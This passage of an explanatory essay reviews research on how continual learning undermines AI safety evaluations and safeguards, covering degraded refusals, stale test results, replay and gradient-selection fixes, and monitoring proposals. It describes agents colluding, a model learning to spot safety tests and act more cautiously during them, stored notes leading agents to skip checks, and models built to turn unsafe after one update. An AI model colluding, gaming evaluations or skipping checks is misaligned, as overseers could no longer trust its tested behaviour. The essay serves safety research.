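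Conduct can also spread because agents see it succeed, even if no copy tries to recruit the others. Han and colleagues had eight agents repeatedly decide whether to collude, and each could see what all the others had done and earned. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Although the agents' training had discouraged collusion, it increased over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures deterred the agents from colluding. These were copies of a small model playing a simple game, but the result suggests that what spreads through a shared record depends heavily on what succeeds at first.

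### Why values might hold, or improve

One reason not to expect much harmful change is character training, which teaches a model a consistent personality and set of values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better methods will make this character hard to override. A company that updates its model every day, much as Cursor updates Composer, could include a little character training in each update.

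*Open Character Training* (2025) found that a character learned through training held up better against hostile prompts than one described in the model's instructions. Hostile prompts are a different test from months of further training, which the chemistry experiment resembles more closely. Some models in that experiment had learned their values from the start of pretraining. Further training weakened those values, but they remained stronger than the other models'. Learning values early did not clearly protect the models' refusals, which only replay preserved. A model's broader values may therefore be more durable than its refusals, at least over one round of training.

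Many jobs also give an agent little reason to misbehave. A bookkeeping assistant whose errors are discovered at the end of each month would learn to be careful and to report problems early. This is a fair reply to the comparison with salespeople, but it doesn't address Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after only harmless tasks.

Reflection could improve values as well as distort them. People have extended their concern to strangers and animals partly by noticing that their earlier views were inconsistent. On a smaller scale, the agent that wrote a warning about the malicious instruction used its judgement to correct something an earlier session had left behind.

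Continual learning could also let developers retrain an agent on a new kind of situation as soon as it misjudges one, which might work better than adding another line to its instructions. The essay notes that methods that teach skills well may not correct values equally well.

Corrections also have to reach everything the original mistake has influenced. A bad note may already have shaped a summary, a skill file and several later notes by the time somebody deletes it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, found little evidence on repairing the material affected by a mistake, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

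An agent that remembers its past could also explain its actions better. Some reasoning models lose the record of their reasoning after each answer, so they may no longer have the information they need to explain what they did. A lasting memory would keep that information, though the agent would still have to report it honestly. If the memory is in ordinary language, people can read it too. One commenter on the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better sign of its values than what it tells people, because it is harder to fake.

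Herd has since become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though he says he is still not very optimistic. He thinks nobody yet knows how much continual learning it would take to undermine current safety assumptions.

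## Which safety checks assume that the model stays fixed?

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it, so the released model is the same as the one they tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that a test result then stays valid until the developer releases a new version, which testers can examine in turn. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the result describes only the version that testers examined.

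The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with exploiting known software flaws. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it could change in three ways without anyone attacking it. It could learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It could also start to refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, and a model that learns from their satisfaction would learn to give way. Finally, it might learn to recognise the formal wording of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

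### How quickly a test result goes out of date

At its fastest pace, Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 34 a week. If a full set of safety tests took three days, about 14 newer versions would have appeared by the time the results were ready. Each version stays frozen until the next one replaces it, so Cursor can run quicker tests before each release. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce about 5 million versions a week in total.

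Quick tests can miss slow changes. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 harmful requests has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it can't reliably detect the effect of one update. After ten weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would have had 336 updates and would refuse only about 65% of harmful requests. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one might approve every update. Comparing each version with the one that passed the full tests would show the decline much sooner.

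Other safeguards also depend on a fixed version. A model card, the developer's published account of what a model can do and where it fails, describes the model at one point in time. If a model kept learning, accident investigators would have to work out whether the original training, later learning or both had caused an accident, and auditors would need continuing access to the weights and the training data. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the leading models, but two months later Cursor described its five-hour cycle for a specialised product.

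### Behavioural tests, data filters and final safety training

Behavioural tests put a model in invented situations and record what it does. Developers can run thousands of them automatically on a model with an empty memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that these tests will reveal less about an agent with months of memories. A developer could write an artificial memory bank of the right size, but the entries in a real one depend on each other. A note from March might lead an agent to take on a job in April, and that job might teach it a lesson that it applies in June. Months of such history are hard to invent before release. The developer could instead test copies of the agent regularly while it is in use, which would be expensive, or test it without memories and hope that the results carry over. The essay cautiously suggests that this last option could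 work if updates are limited and stored as text.

Some developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so the model never learns it. The essay cites a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that this filtering is the strongest current defence against later fine-tuning a model to cause harm. Filtering offers much less protection if the model can learn the missing material after release. A frozen model can read such material in its context but absorb only a limited amount that way. A malicious user could also give a continual learner the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a harmful dataset sent to a fine-tuning service, where all the examples can be screened together.

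Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's training, so little follows that could overwrite it. A continual learner keeps learning from its users after safety training, and even harmless lessons can weaken its refusals.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, one after another. The tasks were writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Averaged over all six task orders, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Both models ended up least safe when the science questions came last. A developer could repeat the safety training after every update, but Chan considers the full process too expensive for that.

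### One training step can be enough

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model's answers can reveal about its behaviour after the next update. Given a list of forbidden question-answer pairs, a model is aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. It is robustly aligned for a given set of training data if this remains true after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step. The paper proves that alignment doesn't guarantee robust alignment, and that no amount of questioning can establish that a model is robustly aligned.

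The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, the output equals the input. With weights of 10 and 0.1, it does too, so no question can tell the two networks apart. Now train both for one step on an input of 1 with a target of 2. The usual rule adds this amount to each weight:

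step size × (target − output) × input × the other weight

With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Output for an input of 1, before | Output for an input of 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Second | 10 and 0.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 1 | 11.01 |

The actual proof uses large matrices instead of single weights, which leaves enough freedom to choose weights that will produce a particular forbidden answer after the step. With a hidden layer of *h* units, a single step can produce up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers.

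The theorem applies to networks that meet certain regularity conditions. It shows that a fragile version exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The definition is also strict, because it requires safe behaviour even after a step large enough to damage the model in other ways.

To find out whether real language models can be this fragile, the team built some on purpose. They trained models to behave well now but badly after one step on 32 harmless examples of following instructions. The table compares their fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B with the ordinary model:

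| Test | Fragile model before the step | Fragile model after | Ordinary model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 8.5% | 97.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 54.9% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Score for revealing facts it should have forgotten | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The effect depended on the examples used in the update and on the step size. Other examples from the same dataset had almost as strong an effect as the original 32, but after a step on mathematics problems the fragile Llama still answered 92.3% of the harmful requests safely. With the smallest step size, the team could not make a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterward. Bakman and colleagues also report, in a short summary, that the failure can last for hundreds of update steps.

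They do not claim that ordinary training often makes models this fragile, and the ordinary models stayed safe after the same step. The result is therefore strong evidence about what tests of a model's answers can't guarantee, but it tells us little about how often such failures will happen. Developers could also test a copy of the model after a few updates. The choice of updates would matter, since updating on mathematics problems alone would have missed most of the fragile Llama's faults.

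### Limits on how far updates may go

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, under which a released model would have to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version and would be tested again if it moved too far. *Continual-ARC* (2026) recommends trust-region updates, which limit how much each step can change the model. Neither proposal comes with test results, and experiments with similar limits have had mixed success.

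Bach and colleagues trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rate over the stages of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 36.7% with ordinary training. A penalty for departing from the original model's answers lowered it only to 33.5%, and a cap on the size of each step lowered it to 31.2%. A penalty for changing the most important weights lowered it to 17.4%, but on Llama 3.1 this penalty only reduced the rate from 44.2% to 40.2%. This kind of penalty can also obstruct learning. In *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with it to write code solved 8.5% of the test problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training.

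How far a model's weights have moved is a poor guide to how unsafe the model has become. Bach's team cite earlier work which found that safety can collapse abruptly when the weights cross a boundary, so a small change near the boundary could do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

The Oxford essay proposes monitoring the parts of the network that produce safe behaviour. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's answers changed. There are no mature tools for tracking these features as a network learns.

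An experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shows that preserving a pattern of activations linked to refusal doesn't guarantee safety. After retraining, they scored the pattern's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning the same direction. One retrained version of Mistral scored 0.98 but gave harmful answers to 46.7% of harmful requests. Another scored 0.72 and gave harmful answers to 1.0%. The measure is crude because it tracks only one pattern.

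### Updates that people can read or undo

If an agent stores what it learns as text, people can read it, a filter can check it, and someone can delete a harmful note. Nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights as reliably.

However, learning through text may be less effective than training the weights. In *Continual-ARC*'s tests, most agent programs did not learn measurably from a short series of tasks, but a method that trained the weights did, with help from a stronger model. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned in a few files.

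Readable notes can still be harmful. In experiments by Shao's and Zhao's teams, notes from ordinary work weakened agents' refusals. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that stored experience can encourage agents to skip checks that the current task needs. For example, a note that a backup has never failed could encourage an agent to skip checking it, though most readers would think the note harmless. The agents in these studies learned as they worked, which is closer to real use than a single round of fine-tuning. It remains to be tested whether people would spot the dangerous notes in time.

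With reversible updates, a developer can return to an earlier version or hold an update back until it passes a check. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests not learning from outputs that a monitor rejects, and expects this to reduce capability only slightly, though it reports no experiment. *ENGRAM* (2026) puts a release gate between training and use. It trains a low-rank addition to the model on a mix of new and older examples, then loads and verifies it. If training or loading fails, the existing approvals do not change.

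The main drawbacks are delay and storage. Keeping 34 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 476 gigabytes a week, although low-rank additions are far smaller. Restoring old weights can't recall an email the model has already sent, and somebody has to notice the fault before restoring them.

A company could also keep its continually learning model in-house and release frozen snapshots as fast as it can test them. This would preserve the usual order of training, testing and release. But customers would have to wait for the next snapshot, and the company's own staff would still be working with a model that had changed since its last full test.

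### Repeating safety lessons

The same essay proposes including a little character training in every daily update. This would add computation and delay to each cycle, and nobody has yet tested it on a model that learns from its users. The closest method with results is replaying earlier safety examples.

Alssum's team first gave LLaMA2-7B 10,000 safety examples. They then trained it on school mathematics, film-review ratings or Python programming, and compared ordinary training with several ways of preventing forgetting. The method they recommend, dark experience replay, stores harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises:

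error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 5 at the start of a refusal, and training on mathematics has lowered it to 3. The squared difference is 4, and reducing that difference pushes the score back up toward 5, even though the mathematics problems are unrelated to refusals.

Adding 250 safety examples to 5,000 mathematics problems cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 0.5%. The rate fell from 6.2% to 0.7% for film reviews and, with 500 safety examples, from 46.4% to 0.5% for programming. In a mathematics test, it fell from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. The method also slightly reduced the share of mathematics problems solved, from 24.8% to 22.0%, and led to more refusals of harmless requests. When a tenth of the mathematics training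 data was harmful, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% without it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two effects that replay can have. It can teach the model good answers to the safety examples, or it can preserve the scores that the original model gave. They mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. These are the averages for three of the task orders, with "harmless refused" referring to difficult requests that resemble harmful ones:

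| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Teaching good answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Preserving original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Preserving the original scores left Mistral unsafe because it also preserved the model's original faults. It probably worked better for Alssum and colleagues because they had just given their model extensive safety training. Models with replay did about as well on the new tasks as models without it, so a developer who checked only task scores would not notice that Mistral had started refusing most of the difficult harmless requests. In two task orders, a larger share of harmless examples in the replayed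 data reduced these refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points but raised the rate of harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach's team avoid the need for safety examples by leaving out the new examples that call for the biggest weight changes. For each batch of training data, their method works as follows:

1. Discard examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low.
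2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

If five examples had gradients of size 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and all passed the first step, the method would keep the one of size 3. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | Ordinary training | Random selection | Medium gradients | Smallest gradients |
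|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Random selection also helped a little, but the choice of examples clearly mattered more. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safest, but those models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks than models trained on examples with medium gradients. The method needs 51% more computing. It might also discard some of what an assistant most needs to learn, since a correction that contradicts the model's predictions tends to produce a large gradient. In these experiments, many of the large gradients came from mismatched style, such as a one-word answer where the model would normally write a paragraph.

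None of these experiments on replay or selection involved a system that learned from its users. The researchers prepared the datasets in advance and trained on at most four tasks in a row. A released assistant might go through hundreds of updates with no clear boundaries between tasks, and its users might change over time.

### Testing a model while it changes

Chan suggests some checks that could continue after release, such as online classifiers that examine a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Probes that read the model's activations can do this about as well as a second language model, at a fraction of the cost. But a probe trained on the original network might become less accurate as the network changed, so developers would have to keep checking the probe too.

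Metamorphic testing checks whether a model treats related cases consistently, and doesn't need a list of correct answers. Chan's example is a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. If the laws change between 2025 and 2030, the correct behaviour changes, but the test still applies. Similarly, an assistant that refuses a request in English for help stalking a neighbour should also refuse the same request in Portuguese. But a model that helped in both languages would pass, so the method can reveal inconsistency but can't show that the model is safe.

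Chan also calls for evaluations that need few enough resources to run often. The model may learn to pass them, especially if its answers during a test become part of its training data. Developers could reduce this risk by testing a copy and then discarding it. But if they keep releasing whichever version passes the same test, they will still select for models that do well on it, whether or not those models are safer. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied the proposed classifiers and metamorphic tests to continual learning, and thinks that they probably won't be enough.
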